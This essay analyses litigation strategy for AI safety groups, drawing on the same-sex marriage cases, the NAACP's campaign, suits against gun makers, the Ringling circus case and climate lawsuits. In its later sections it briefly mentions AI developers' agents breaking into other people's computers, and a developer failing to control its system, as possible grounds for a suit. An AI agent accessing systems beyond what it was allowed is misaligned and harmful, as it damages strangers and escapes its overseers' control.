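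Three couples in Hawaii sued for marriage licenses in 1991 with a private lawyer, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the gay rights group Lambda Legal had declined to join. Two years later the state's highest court ruled that Hawaii would need an exceptionally strong reason to refuse them. Nobody married as a result, but Congress responded in 1996 with the Defense of Marriage Act (DOMA), which barred federal recognition of same-sex marriages and let each state refuse to recognize those performed in other states. By the end of 1999 more than thirty states had passed their own bans.

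When the legal groups later chose their own cases, they studied how easily voters could undo a victory as well as how the judges might rule.

| Ruling | Who brought the case | How the state could overturn it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1993 | Three couples and a private lawyer | The legislature proposes an amendment and voters approve it | In 1998 voters let the legislature ban same-sex marriage |
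| Vermont, 1999 | A legal group and local lawyers | A slow process that needs two successive legislatures | Civil unions in 2000, and marriage by legislation in 2009 |
| Massachusetts, 2003 | The same legal group | Two successive legislatures, then voters | Couples could marry from May 2004, and the ruling stood |
| California, 2008 | San Francisco, couples and legal groups, after the mayor had issued licenses on his own authority | A petition and a simple majority of voters | Voters overturned it within six months |
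| Iowa, 2009 | Lambda Legal | Two successive legislatures, then voters | The ruling stood, but voters removed three of the judges |

A state's slow amendment process protected a ruling only in that state. After the Massachusetts decision, voters in 23 other states added bans on same-sex marriage to their constitutions between 2004 and 2006. Arizona, California and Florida followed in November 2008 and North Carolina in 2012, for a total of 27 states since the decision.

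In June 2008, days before same-sex couples could start marrying under that year's California ruling, nine national groups published "Make Change, Not Lawsuits", a statement for couples planning to marry there. It advised them to ask their employers and neighbors to honor their marriages but generally not to sue (ACLU, *LGBT Organizations Urge Couples Marrying in California to "Make Change, Not Lawsuits"*, 2008). The groups argued that the Supreme Court rarely accepts a major social change until many states have, and that bad rulings could take years to reverse (Los Angeles Times, *Gay pairs are urged not to sue*).

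### The lawsuit that the movement did not want

In May 2009 a new organization that had no part in this planning challenged California's ban in federal court. Its lawyers were Theodore Olson and David Boies, who had argued against each other over the 2000 presidential election. The case, *Perry*, asked directly for a national right to marry, which the legal groups were saving for last. The groups published a letter against "premature lawsuits" on the day the organization announced the suit, and Nan Hunter, who had founded the ACLU's project on gay rights, called the case "reckless", according to Queerty's *There's Still a Helluva Lot of Infighting Between Gay Inc. and Olson/Boies* (2010).

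The groups first tried to talk the lawyers out of *Perry*, then asked to join the case, but the judge refused. After that, they helped by filing supporting briefs and offering to find experts, because a badly argued *Perry* would have hurt them as much as anyone. They also hurried their own challenges to DOMA, which raised a narrower question. *Fighting Chance* reports one lawyer's view that the worst outcome would have been for *Perry* to reach the Supreme Court with no DOMA case beside it.

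Both questions reached the Court, which ruled on them on the same day in June 2013. Edith Windsor had paid a large federal estate tax when her wife died, because DOMA did not recognize their marriage. The Court struck down that part of the law by five votes to four. In *Perry* it avoided the main question. California's officials had refused to defend the ban, and the Court ruled that the campaigners who had put it on the ballot lacked standing to defend it instead. The trial judge's decision for the couples therefore stood, and same-sex marriages resumed in California.

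Lower courts quickly applied the *Windsor* ruling to state bans. The number of states allowing same-sex marriage rose from 13 in June 2013 to more than 35 two years later, mostly because judges had struck down the bans. In June 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that every state must allow it.

The outcome in California does not show that the outsiders were right to ignore the experts. The couples got their marriages back, but the disaster was avoided partly because the Court did not rule on the national question. If the justices had ruled on it in 2013, before judges across the country had applied *Windsor*, the couples might well have lost. *Perry* also relied on arguments that the organized groups had prepared.

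### Did the rulings help or hurt?

Rosenberg thinks courts rarely change society unless politicians and the public already want the change. Michael Klarman, a legal historian, thinks they can do harm. He argues that *Brown* weakened white moderates in the South and brought hard-line segregationists to power. In his account, the ruling eventually helped because television showed those politicians' police attacking peaceful protesters, which appalled Northern voters. He sees the Massachusetts marriage ruling as a similar mistake, which helped reelect President George W. Bush in 2004 and so put two more conservatives on the Supreme Court.

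The main reply on marriage is *Beyond Backlash* (Keck, 2009), by the political scientist Thomas Keck. It accepts that the rulings provoked the bans and probably cost Democrats some close races. But no state allowed same-sex marriage before the lawsuits, Keck points out, so most of the bans took away nothing that couples already had. Public employees were an exception, and Michigan's top court ruled that they could no longer receive benefits for their same-sex partners. Keck weighs this against what gay people gained elsewhere between 1993 and 2008. The number of states that banned job discrimination against them rose from 8 to 20, and eleven states gave same-sex couples a broader set of legal rights, which none had done before. Legislators who avoided the subject in 1993 came to see civil unions as the cautious compromise.

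Michael McCann, whose work Keck draws on, studied women's campaigns for equal pay and found that lawsuits helped recruit and organize workers even where judges later rejected the legal argument. He sees a ruling as a resource that people may or may not use. On this view, Rosenberg's percentages are the wrong test because they measure whether officials obeyed and leave out how other people responded to the news. *The Long Walk Home to Politics*, a review of Rosenberg's book, similarly argues that he overvalues what he can count.

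Rosenberg reasonably answers that anybody can claim a ruling inspired people. He looked for signs that *Brown* had inspired the civil rights movement and found few, though the historian and activist Roger Wilkins insisted at a Wilson Center seminar that it had changed what Black Americans expected.

Several kinds of evidence can separate the two sides better than testimony about inspiration:

- **Opinion polls.** If rulings turned the public against a cause, support should have fallen and stayed down. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought gay relationships should be legal dropped by about ten points in the summer of 2003, after the Supreme Court struck down the sodomy laws, but recovered within a few years. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015.
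- **Victories outside court.** Klarman's argument requires rulings to provoke more anger than new laws do. But in 1977, after officials in Miami's county banned discrimination against gay people, the singer Anita Bryant led a successful campaign to repeal the ban, and Florida outlawed adoption by gay people. Keck lists many later examples.
- **Who did the mobilizing.** Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, examined the Iowa election in which voters removed three judges. They concluded that activists and donors had organized the opposition, and that ordinary voters had not changed their minds.
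- **The alternatives.** Critics say that the movement should have lobbied for smaller reforms first. But the national groups did not start the Hawaii case and could not have stopped it, and no state legislature had given same-sex couples even limited recognition by then.

This evidence mostly favors Keck on marriage. Calvin TerBeek, reviewing Keck's later book, also thought Klarman's strongest claim was overstated, since the backlash had reversed. But nobody can show how much of the change in opinion the lawsuits caused. The Netherlands introduced same-sex marriage through its parliament in 2001, and opinion moved the same way in many countries that had no such lawsuits. The backlash also lasted about ten years, a long time for couples who needed to share health insurance.

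Rosenberg has the better case on desegregation in the first decade after *Brown*. Much of the difference between the two campaigns probably comes from who had to obey. *Brown* required thousands of hostile school boards to reorganize their schools, whereas *Obergefell* required county clerks to issue the same marriage license to more couples. An order against a handful of AI developers would be easier to enforce than *Brown*, because a judge can fine a company every day until it complies. It would be harder to enforce than *Obergefell*, because outsiders can see whether a clerk has issued a license but not what a company is training.

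### Winning without publicity

While the fight over same-sex marriage drew headlines and ballot measures, gay parents were winning cases about their children with little publicity. The political scientist Alison Gash compared the two in *Below the Radar* (2015). The parents' lawyers worked in family courts, which often seal their files, and asked a judge to decide only what was best for one particular child. They avoided appeals where they could and held no press conferences. By the time opponents noticed, judges in many states had been approving adoptions by gay parents for years, and the families were hard to undo. Gash found that these cases met much less organized resistance than marriage did.

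Lawyers interviewed for *Fighting Chance* described the same approach. In states where they expected to lose on marriage, they deliberately kept the word out of their parenting cases.

Gash's comparison of parenting and marriage cases is imperfect, because a judge who refuses a parent's request may directly harm a child, and no child's home depended as directly on a marriage license. But parenting also met fierce resistance when it became a public issue. In 2008, Arkansas voters barred unmarried couples from fostering or adopting. This suggests the lack of publicity did help the parenting cases.

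A sealed ruling by a trial judge binds no other court and persuades nobody outside the courtroom. Seeking such rulings works when a movement can win its goal one family at a time. A safety group could use this approach to defend an employee whom a company has punished for raising concerns, or to get documents through a records request. The group could not stop a training run that way, and a suit against OpenAI or Google would quickly make the news even if the group wanted to avoid publicity.

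### Sequencing with only a few years left

The NAACP took 19 years to get from Houston's first cases to *Brown*, and 22 years passed between the Hawaii ruling and *Obergefell*. Many people in AI safety expect systems that could cause a catastrophe to arrive within a few years, so they can't simply copy either campaign.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when it still makes sense to wait. Suppose a group's most ambitious case has a 15% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance after six years of smaller wins. Suppose too that each year there is some chance that AI development passes the point where a ruling could help.

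- At 10% a year, the chance that a ruling after six years would still be useful is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Waiting gives 0.6 × 0.53, or about 32%, which is twice as good as suing now.
- At 30% a year, that chance falls to about 12%. Waiting gives about 7%, which is half as good as suing now.

The two options are equal at about 21% a year, an average wait of a little under five years, so even a board with fairly short timelines may do better to start small. The calculation leaves out the damage that an early defeat does to later cases. That is another reason to wait, though it matters less to people who expect few later cases. The calculation also assumes that the smaller cases succeed and that the judges notice.

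A group can also shorten the sequence by running its stages at the same time. After *Windsor*, lawyers challenged bans in dozens of states at once and reached *Obergefell* in only two years. AI litigants can already build on several early rulings, such as the decision that let Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI proceed. A group that sues over a documented break-in or a false statement about safety asks a judge for much less than one that seeks a freeze on development. If it succeeds, lawyers in the next case can cite a finding that a developer failed to control its system.

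Houston's method has a weakness when applied to AI developers. A Southern state could not easily give up having a law school, so it had to fund an equal one for Black students or admit them to the existing one. A developer that loses a case over a broken safety promise can promise less next time, which would leave the group with a precedent but without the commitment. The group should therefore prefer claims based on duties that the company can't withdraw from, such as the legal duty not to break into other people's computers.

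AI models also change faster than segregation laws did. Those laws barely changed between Houston's first case and *Brown*, so each ruling applied to the next state, whereas a finding about one AI model may have little bearing on its successor.

### When somebody else files first

Even a good sequence of lawsuits depends on other people holding off from suing at the wrong time. *Divided We Litigate* (Rubenstein, 1997) describes rules of procedure and legal ethics that treat lawsuits as the business of individuals, although one person's case can affect a whole movement. Nobody needs a movement's permission to sue, and a lawyer owes loyalty to the client. One private lawyer in the marriage cases said "that's not my job" when movement groups warned of a backlash.

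Persuasion works better if it starts early. *Fighting Chance* found that private firms with long-standing ties to the gay rights groups deferred to them on strategy almost as they would to clients, while the firms that clashed with the groups had no such ties. One lawyer with those ties believed he could win a marriage case but didn't file it. Safety groups could build similar relationships now with the plaintiffs' firms suing chatbot companies, for example by lending them technical experts.

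If persuasion fails, a group can try to narrow the case. In the 1960s, a lawyer unconnected to the NAACP brought a death penalty case to the Supreme Court before the NAACP's lawyers were ready. The NAACP's lawyers filed an amicus brief asking the justices to leave one weak issue for later. The justices did so, which annoyed the lawyer who had brought the case, as Tushnet recounts. Conservative legal groups later preferred to wait until the Court had agreed to hear a promising case and then offer to take it over, so they didn't have to pay for all the cases that failed earlier.

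Movements have occasionally paid to settle a case before a court could rule on it. In 1997 the Supreme Court was about to hear the case of a white teacher in New Jersey. Her school board had laid her off and kept an equally senior Black colleague for the sake of diversity. Civil rights groups feared that the Court would rule against affirmative action nationwide, so they raised about 70% of the $433,500 that the board paid her to settle.

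A safety group should save this kind of effort for cases that are heading to an appeals court. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed Tam Hunt's attempt to stop OpenAI, and the decision bound nobody outside the case. If Hunt had appealed and lost in a published opinion, federal judges in nine western states, including California, would have had to follow it.

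## Checking how a lawsuit could leave the cause worse off

Tam Hunt's defeat did very little harm to other people, but some lawsuits have done lasting damage. American cities sued gun makers, and Congress responded by shielding the industry from most such claims. Animal welfare groups sued a circus and ended up paying its owner $25 million. Young people sued the US government over climate change, and judges have since used the resulting precedent to dismiss narrower cases. In each of these three cases, a careful board could have foreseen some of the harm.

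### Cities sue the gun makers

In the autumn of 1998, New Orleans and Chicago sued the gun industry. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and four distributors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). The city argued that they had created a public nuisance that raised its spending on police, firefighters and its public hospital. States suing tobacco companies had just shown that a government could base a claim on its own costs, and about thirty cities and counties sued gun companies over the next few years.

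Smith & Wesson, a leading handgun maker, tried to get out of the lawsuits in March 2000 by signing an agreement with the Clinton administration and several of the cities. The company promised to fit locks to its handguns, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and supply only dealers who followed a code of conduct. The code applied to every brand a dealer stocked, and it barred dealers from selling at gun shows unless every buyer there had passed a background check.

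Gun owners saw the deal as a betrayal. The National Rifle Association condemned it, and customers and dealers boycotted the company. Its British owner, which had paid about $112 million for it in 1987, sold it in 2001 for $15 million plus debts. No other manufacturer signed, and the Bush administration let the agreement lapse. Liggett had broken with the other tobacco companies without losing its customers, probably because few smokers cared about their cigarette maker's legal dealings as strongly as many gun buyers did.

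The cities had an early warning of how legislators would react. Georgia barred its cities from suing gun makers in February 1999, within days of Atlanta's suit. Louisiana passed a law that ended New Orleans's case, and the state's highest court upheld the law. By 2005 about thirty states had similar laws. That year Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act by 65 votes to 31 in the Senate and 283 to 144 in the House. The act bars most suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products, and it required courts to dismiss pending ones.

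Senator Larry Craig, the bill's sponsor, called the suits abusive and said they did nothing to curb gun crime. Opponents of the bill answered that only 57 of some ten million injury suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry. Senator Dianne Feinstein said no other industry had such protection. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed suits over reckless conduct, but the final law left out that exception.

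The cities may not have lost much, because their cases were going badly: Illinois's highest court had thrown out Chicago's suit in 2004. Victims who had no part in the cities' lawsuits lost more. Sandy and Lonnie Phillips, whose daughter died in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, sued the online shops that had supplied the gunman. A judge dismissed the case and, under Colorado's own immunity law, ordered the couple to pay more than $200,000 towards the shops' legal fees.

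One exception in the federal law lets a victim sue if a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and that caused the harm. Federal appeals courts in New York and California held that general nuisance laws don't qualify for this exception. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court held that the state's unfair trade practices law does qualify, so families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School could sue over advertisements that they said promoted a rifle for waging war. They settled with Remington for $73 million in 2022, nine years after the shooting. California and New Jersey then passed consumer-protection laws written for the gun industry.

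The Supreme Court kept the exception narrow in June 2025. Mexico had sued seven manufacturers and a distributor, arguing that they helped dealers who supplied drug cartels. All nine justices ruled against it because it had not identified any particular illegal sale that the companies had assisted. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* describes the ruling as a win for the industry that did not give it total protection. That description is fair, but twenty years after the Act, lawyers for gun victims were still arguing about its exceptions.

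Other industries now want the same protection. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Mullenix on Industrywide Legislative Liability Immunity* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Harriet Hageman introduced a bill in April 2026, modeled on the gun law, that would end nearly all climate lawsuits against energy companies, including pending ones.

### The circus and its paid witness

In 2000 the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) and two other groups sued Feld Entertainment, which owned the Ringling Bros. and Barnum & Bailey Circus. They argued that chaining Asian elephants and striking them with bullhooks (rods with a metal hook) broke the Endangered Species Act. Elephants can't sue, so the groups needed a person whom the treatment had injured. They relied on Tom Rider, who had worked in the circus's elephant barn for about two years and said it hurt him to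 see animals he loved being mistreated.

A judge dismissed the case in 2001 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. In 2003 an appeals court revived it on condition that Rider could prove his injury, as Feld Entertainment's *ASPCA Pays $9.3 Million* recounts. After that, the case depended on whether a judge would believe Rider.

The trial lasted six weeks in early 2009. That December, Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that neither Rider nor another animal group that had joined later had standing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge rules in favor of Ringling Bros* (2009). He called Rider "essentially a paid plaintiff and fact witness". The court found that Rider had received at least $190,000, according to a Feld press release reposted by the blog Circus No Spin (2010). The animal groups said the money supported his work speaking to the press about elephants. But it had come from people whose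 case needed his testimony, and the circus's lawyers could show that he had made a false statement under oath. The judge never decided whether the circus had mistreated its elephants.

Feld had meanwhile sued the groups under a racketeering law that Congress wrote mainly for organized crime. The ASPCA paid $9.3 million in 2012 to settle its part, WHYY's *Animal rights group settles lawsuit with Ringling* reported. Judge Sullivan then ordered the remaining groups to pay Feld's legal fees, which the company put at more than $20 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Animal rights groups to pay attorney fees after losing suit*. Those groups settled for $15.75 million in 2014. Feld Entertainment's *Humane Society of the United States and Co-Defendants Pay $15.75 Million Settlement* quotes the court as calling the groups' suit "frivolous and vexatious".

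The Humane Society, which had not filed the case, became involved in 2005 when it combined with the Fund for Animals, one of the original plaintiffs. The Humane Society and the ASPCA survived because they were the two richest animal charities in the country. Animal People reported in *ASPCA pays Ringling $9.3 million to end litigation* that fewer than 25 American animal charities had an annual budget as large as the ASPCA's payment.

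The circus retired its elephants in May 2016 and closed a year later, though it has since returned without animals. The ABA Journal's *Ringling Bros. closure hasn't stopped advocates* suggests that evidence from the failed lawsuit had left the circus in trouble. This is plausible because Kenneth Feld, the circus's chief executive, had admitted in court that handlers struck the elephants with bullhooks, and campaigners could quote him to city councils. When Feld announced the retirement, the company complained about the growing number of local restrictions. Los Angeles and Oakland had voted to ban bullhooks, and a touring show can't easily leave its elephants behind for some stops.

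The lawsuit may have helped the elephants, mainly by producing evidence. But the groups could have got the same testimony with a plaintiff they had not paid. The money they lost would also have funded many local campaigns of the kind that seem to have worked.

### A remedy too large for a judge

The *Juliana* plaintiffs had evidence that climate change had already harmed them. One had left her home on the Navajo reservation because water was scarce, and another had repeatedly fled floods. They sued the federal government in Oregon in 2015, arguing that its support for fossil fuels violated a constitutional right to a livable climate. They wanted a judge to order the government to carry out a court-approved plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

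In 2018 the Supreme Court declined to halt the case but called the breadth of the claims "striking". The plaintiffs kept the claims as they were.

In January 2020 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, ruled two to one against the plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States*. Hurwitz (2020) wrote for the majority that at least some of them had real injuries and enough evidence of the government's role to go to trial. They lost because of the remedy they sought. Their own experts said that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not be enough without transforming the whole energy system. A judge would have to assess the government's choices on matters such as public transport and renewable energy, and supervise them for decades. The dissenting judge compared the government's conduct to shutting down its only defenses as an asteroid approached.

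The plaintiffs then tried to continue with a narrower request, but the appeals court ordered the case dismissed again. It ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court refused to hear it (Justice Department, 2025).

Twelve days after the 2020 ruling, a lawyer for Chevron, Boutrous (2020), cited it in a letter to another appeals court, which was considering Rhode Island's suit against Chevron and other oil companies. He argued that the ruling showed such disputes belonged in federal court. The argument failed, and Rhode Island's case stayed in state court.

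The *Juliana* decision hurt later youth plaintiffs more. In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 young people challenged only three of President Trump's executive orders on energy. A federal judge in Montana dismissed the case in October 2025 because he considered *Juliana* binding. The Ninth Circuit agreed in June 2026, saying the new request would also need "extensive judicial supervision" (Inside Climate News, *Appeals Court Affirms Dismissal of Youth Climate Case Against Trump*). Two months earlier, the same court had dismissed a youth case about how the government values future climate damage, also for lack of standing (Adler 2026, *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*). Jaffe (2025), an environmental lawyer, wrote that his doubts about citizens' climate suits kept growing.

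Some lawyers at first expected the damage from *Juliana* to be limited. Lifson, Bustos and Brunstein (2020) pointed out in *Redressability of Climate Change Injuries After Juliana* that the ruling's most sweeping passage, which suggested that a remedy must solve climate change, was only a comment and did not bind later judges. They were right about that passage, but the Ninth Circuit could still dismiss *Lighthiser* on the narrower ground that judges may not supervise energy policy. The Center for Progressive Reform blamed the judges, saying they could have ignored the broad request and ordered something smaller. That may be true, but a group should not file a case that depends on the judge narrowing its request.

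The plaintiffs' lawyers at Our Children's Trust view the case more favorably, and their *Juliana v. U.S* (2025) credits it with starting a global movement. The case was famous, and the same lawyers went on to win in Montana. But the Montana win did not depend on the Ninth Circuit loss, and most of the publicity came before that loss.

### A narrower case in Montana

Sixteen young people sued Montana over its energy policies, and their case came to center on a state law that prohibited agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects. They could rely on Montana's constitution, which, unlike the US Constitution, promises a clean and healthful environment. Early in the case, the trial judge dismissed their request for a plan to cut emissions, and they did not appeal that decision. They won after a seven-day trial, and in December 2024 the Montana Supreme Court upheld the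 result by six votes to one. The court struck down the law but left open whether any particular project needs a climate review, according to the synopsis of *Held v. State of Montana* (2024).

| Case | Court | What the plaintiffs challenged | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Juliana* | Federal | Decades of federal energy policy | A national plan to phase out fossil fuels | Lost in 2020, over in 2025 |
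| *Lighthiser* | Federal | Three executive orders | An order against carrying them out | Lost in 2025 and 2026 |
| *Held* | Montana state | One state law | An end to that law, and at first a state plan | Won in 2024, without the plan |
| *Navahine* | Hawaii state | The state's transport policy | Lower transport emissions | Settled in 2024 |

Jones Day's *Montana Supreme Court Holds State Constitution Includes Protections Against Climate Change* (2025) calls the Hawaii settlement a landmark. The settlement committed the state to the kind of plan that the *Juliana* judges had refused to impose. A defendant can agree to much more than a judge would order, though Hawaii's government was far more sympathetic to the plaintiffs' aims than most defendants are.

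Montana's legislators responded to *Held* with new laws in 2025. One requires agencies to count large projects' emissions but bars them from regulating those emissions, and it excludes emissions from extracting or burning the fuel elsewhere, according to the Mountain Journal. The plaintiffs asked the state's highest court to hear a challenge directly, but it declined that December, so a final answer could take years, according to Eggert, a reporter for Montana Free Press. Our Children's Trust's *Montana Youth Enforce State Climate Victory* announced that they started again in a lower court in January 2026. They are still better off than before *Held*, because ordinary legislation can't repeal a constitutional right. No state constitution mentions AI, so legislators could more easily undo a safety group's victory.

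### Checking the plaintiff, the remedy and the court

A safety group should check whether its case would survive if a judge disbelieved one person. The circus case depended entirely on one person's credibility, and the groups knew this from 2003. When a former employee brings a claim against an AI developer, the group should find out before filing whether the employee holds shares in a rival, has signed a release, or has said something different in old messages. If the employee needs money, a separate organization can pay legal costs under a written agreement that the lawyers disclose. LASST's fund for insiders does not cover living expenses, which seems sensibly cautious.

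A group that sues in its own name also needs records. If it claims that an AI incident took dozens of staff hours from other projects, the developer will ask for timesheets and may ask who encouraged the group to sue. OpenAI has already sent subpoenas to nonprofits that criticized it.

The remedy deserves as much attention as the injury. A group can draft the order it wants the judge to sign and ask how anyone would know if the company had disobeyed it. "Do not access other people's computers without permission" passes this test. "Do not train a more powerful model until it is safe" would require a judge to decide whether each new model is safe, which is worryingly close to the plan in *Juliana*. The group could instead ask for a halt until the company has done something an outsider can check, such as publishing a specified test. If it wants the larger order, it should request the smaller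 one as well, so that the judge can grant that if the larger one is refused.

Suing in state court avoids the federal standing rules but doesn't remove the risk of a bad precedent. In California, a published opinion from any state appeals court binds every trial judge in the state until another appeals court disagrees or the state's supreme court steps in. A group should therefore decide before filing whether it would appeal a loss. If it appeals and loses badly, it can ask the state's supreme court to "depublish" the opinion so that lawyers can't cite it, but the court grants few such requests.

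### Legal fees and California's speech law

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. California has an important exception for suits that target speech. Its "anti-SLAPP" law (the letters stand for "strategic lawsuit against public participation") was meant to protect people whom a company or developer sued for criticizing it, but an AI company can use it too. It works like this:

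1. Within 60 days of receiving the complaint, the company asks the judge to strike out any claim that arises from its speech on a public issue. Discovery normally stops.
2. If the company shows that the claim does arise from such speech, the group has to produce evidence that it could win, usually without having seen the company's files.
3. If the group fails, the claim ends and the judge must order the group to pay the company's legal fees, which can easily run to six figures.
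4. If the group succeeds, the company can appeal at once, which usually freezes the claim for a year or more.

The law does not apply to suits by the attorney general, which gives Rob Bonta another advantage over a nonprofit. It also exempts many claims about what a company told customers about its own products, and suits brought solely in the public interest by plaintiffs who seek no special benefit for themselves. California's supreme court has read the public-interest exemption strictly, so a group that also asks for compensation for itself could lose the exemption.

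A lawsuit is riskiest for a group when it targets a developer's blog posts on safety, its lobbying or its published research. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights, since courts have asked whether software communicates with people or only operates a machine. If they are right, a company would have a weak argument that training a model is speech, although no court has settled the point. Breaking into someone's computer is plainly not speech, so LASST's hacking claim looks fairly safe.

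Asking for a preliminary injunction adds a financial risk, because California judges normally require the plaintiff to put up security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. A few weeks' delay could cost a frontier developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Judges can waive the requirement for plaintiffs who can't afford it, and some would for a charity, but a board should ask its lawyers about this before requesting an injunction. It should also check whether its insurance covers a countersuit, and whether a merger would bring in somebody else's case.

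### What Congress might do to AI lawsuits

The cities that sued gun makers took a risk on behalf of every future victim, and a safety group that sued an AI developer would do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suit has a 10% chance of winning an order that benefits the cause by 100, and a 3% chance of provoking a law that harms other plaintiffs by 500. The expected loss of 15 exceeds the expected gain of 10. The group would get the credit for a win, while bereaved families and state governments would bear most of the loss. Gabriel Weil criticizes AI developers for taking too much risk because others would bear the harm, and the same criticism applies to the group.

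The AI industry has less reliable support in Congress than gun makers had. AI companies have far more money, but few voters would boycott a developer for settling a safety case. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure restricting state AI regulation from a budget bill. Proposals to override state laws continued, though, and in 2026 their sponsors combined them with rules that many safety groups want.

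In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. According to the summary in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

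In October Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators of both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability when companies' AI systems carry out cyberattacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Trahan's two proposals could fit together if a federal right to sue made up for the state laws that Congress displaced. A group should worry if Congress displaced those laws without creating that right.

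The wording of a preemption law can decide which lawsuits survive it. Congress's first cigarette-warning law, in 1965, only barred states from requiring other warning statements, and the Supreme Court later held in the Cipollone family's case that it did not block smokers' suits. The 1969 version barred any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in cigarette advertising. The Court held that this covered jury verdicts as well as statutes, because having to pay damages also makes a company change its conduct.

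The June draft's phrase would probably cover SB 53, which California wrote for frontier developers. Laws that apply to every business, such as those on unfair competition and public nuisance, are more likely to survive. But a company facing an order to stop training would argue that the state was using a general law to target AI development. California's rule that a developer can't blame an autonomous AI for harm, which helps LASST, is also at risk because it is specific to AI. Safety groups that have a say in such a bill should ask for a clause that expressly preserves lawsuits under general state law.

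AI safety groups should also consider how their cases would look to an undecided senator. Gun makers' supporters could say that cities were trying to bankrupt companies for selling a lawful product that worked as intended. Supporters of AI immunity could say something similar about a suit to stop all new models. They would have a harder time defending a company whose agents had broken into a stranger's computers, or one that had misled parents about a chatbot.

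Filing early would not protect a case from Congress, since the gun law ended suits already in court and the bill on climate suits would do the same. A signed settlement or a judgment that is past appeal is much harder for Congress to undo.

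## Dealing with funders who fear confrontation

Law firms often represent bereaved families for a share of any damages. A safety group that asks a judge to restrain a developer wins no money to share, so donors have to pay for most such cases. AI safety has few large donors, and some have owned part of a company that the group might want to sue.

A donor can shape a group's legal strategy without forbidding lawsuits. It can fund groups that don't sue, or require that senior lawyers approve each case as a condition of the grant. Often the donor does nothing, and the group drops a case because it guesses the donor would dislike it. Suppose a donor gives a group $1.2 million a year, and the group's director sees a one-in-four chance of losing the grant by suing. The expected loss over three years is $900,000, which may be more than it costs to get the case past a motion to dismiss. The director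 may then drop the suit without asking the donor, who may not have minded it.

People have long worried that funders will control the work they pay for. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes a law professor who wrote in 1958 that "power to pay means power to control". Today's big foundations prefer gradual change and the persuasion of elites, according to HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026). Lawsuits only partly fit that preference, since they rely on experts and judges but also make enemies. Foundations have still paid for many lawsuits, and historians have used the foundations' files to work out what the money changed.

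### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Charles Garland turned 21 in 1920 and refused his inheritance of about a million dollars. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to take the money and give it to radical causes. From late 1922, a board of socialists, union organizers, liberals and a few Communists met monthly in New York to hand it out (Witt, 2022, *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*). Garland told the directors not to use the money to control anybody's policies. The board's last big grant, in 1930, paid for the start of the NAACP's legal campaign against segregation.

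In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis (2019) calls this grant a case of movement capture, in which funders shift a movement's agenda away from its members' priorities. In the 1920s the NAACP cared most about lynching and mob violence. Its anti-lynching bill passed the House but died in the Senate, and in 1923 it persuaded the Supreme Court that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair. Francis read the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and found that racial violence was the leading subject every year up to 1931, after which education rose sharply.

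She traces the change to decisions inside the Garland Fund. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only Black member of the Fund's board, had advised the Fund to put the campaign against lynching first and listed a fair share of school money last among his five recommendations. In May 1929 the Fund stopped accepting applications and decided to consider only projects sponsored by its directors or their committees. That October a committee proposed a campaign costing about $300,000, in which the smallest item was $10,000 for work on lynching. The final plan, in 1930, asked for $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing. It had no separate program on racial violence, and it passed six votes to five.

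Francis's best evidence is the letters from that spring. Morris Ernst, a lawyer on the Fund's committee, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was slow to send revised costs. White replied that Ernst's wishes were unclear, and that if Ernst spelled them out, "I will give you what you want". He later sent a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions and said he had "no pride of authorship". Francis reads the delay as quiet resistance by someone who could not risk refusing. The NAACP was short of money and had no other large donor, and she argues that funders have the most influence under those conditions.

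Mark Tushnet (1987) gives a less dramatic account in *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education, 1925-1950*. By 1926 the NAACP's annual report already put its legal victories first. Garland money also paid for a series of studies of Southern schools in the NAACP's magazine, which found, for example, that Georgia spent $36.29 a year on each white pupil and $4.59 on each Black one. The magazine's editor, W. E. B. Du Bois, then wrote that there must be a way to bring such children's cases to court. Tushnet thinks these concerns and the good relations between the NAACP and its funder led to the larger plan, though he finds the exact course of their dealings unclear. Francis answers that Du Bois was losing influence within the NAACP and championed many causes, and that the final grant left out his magazine.

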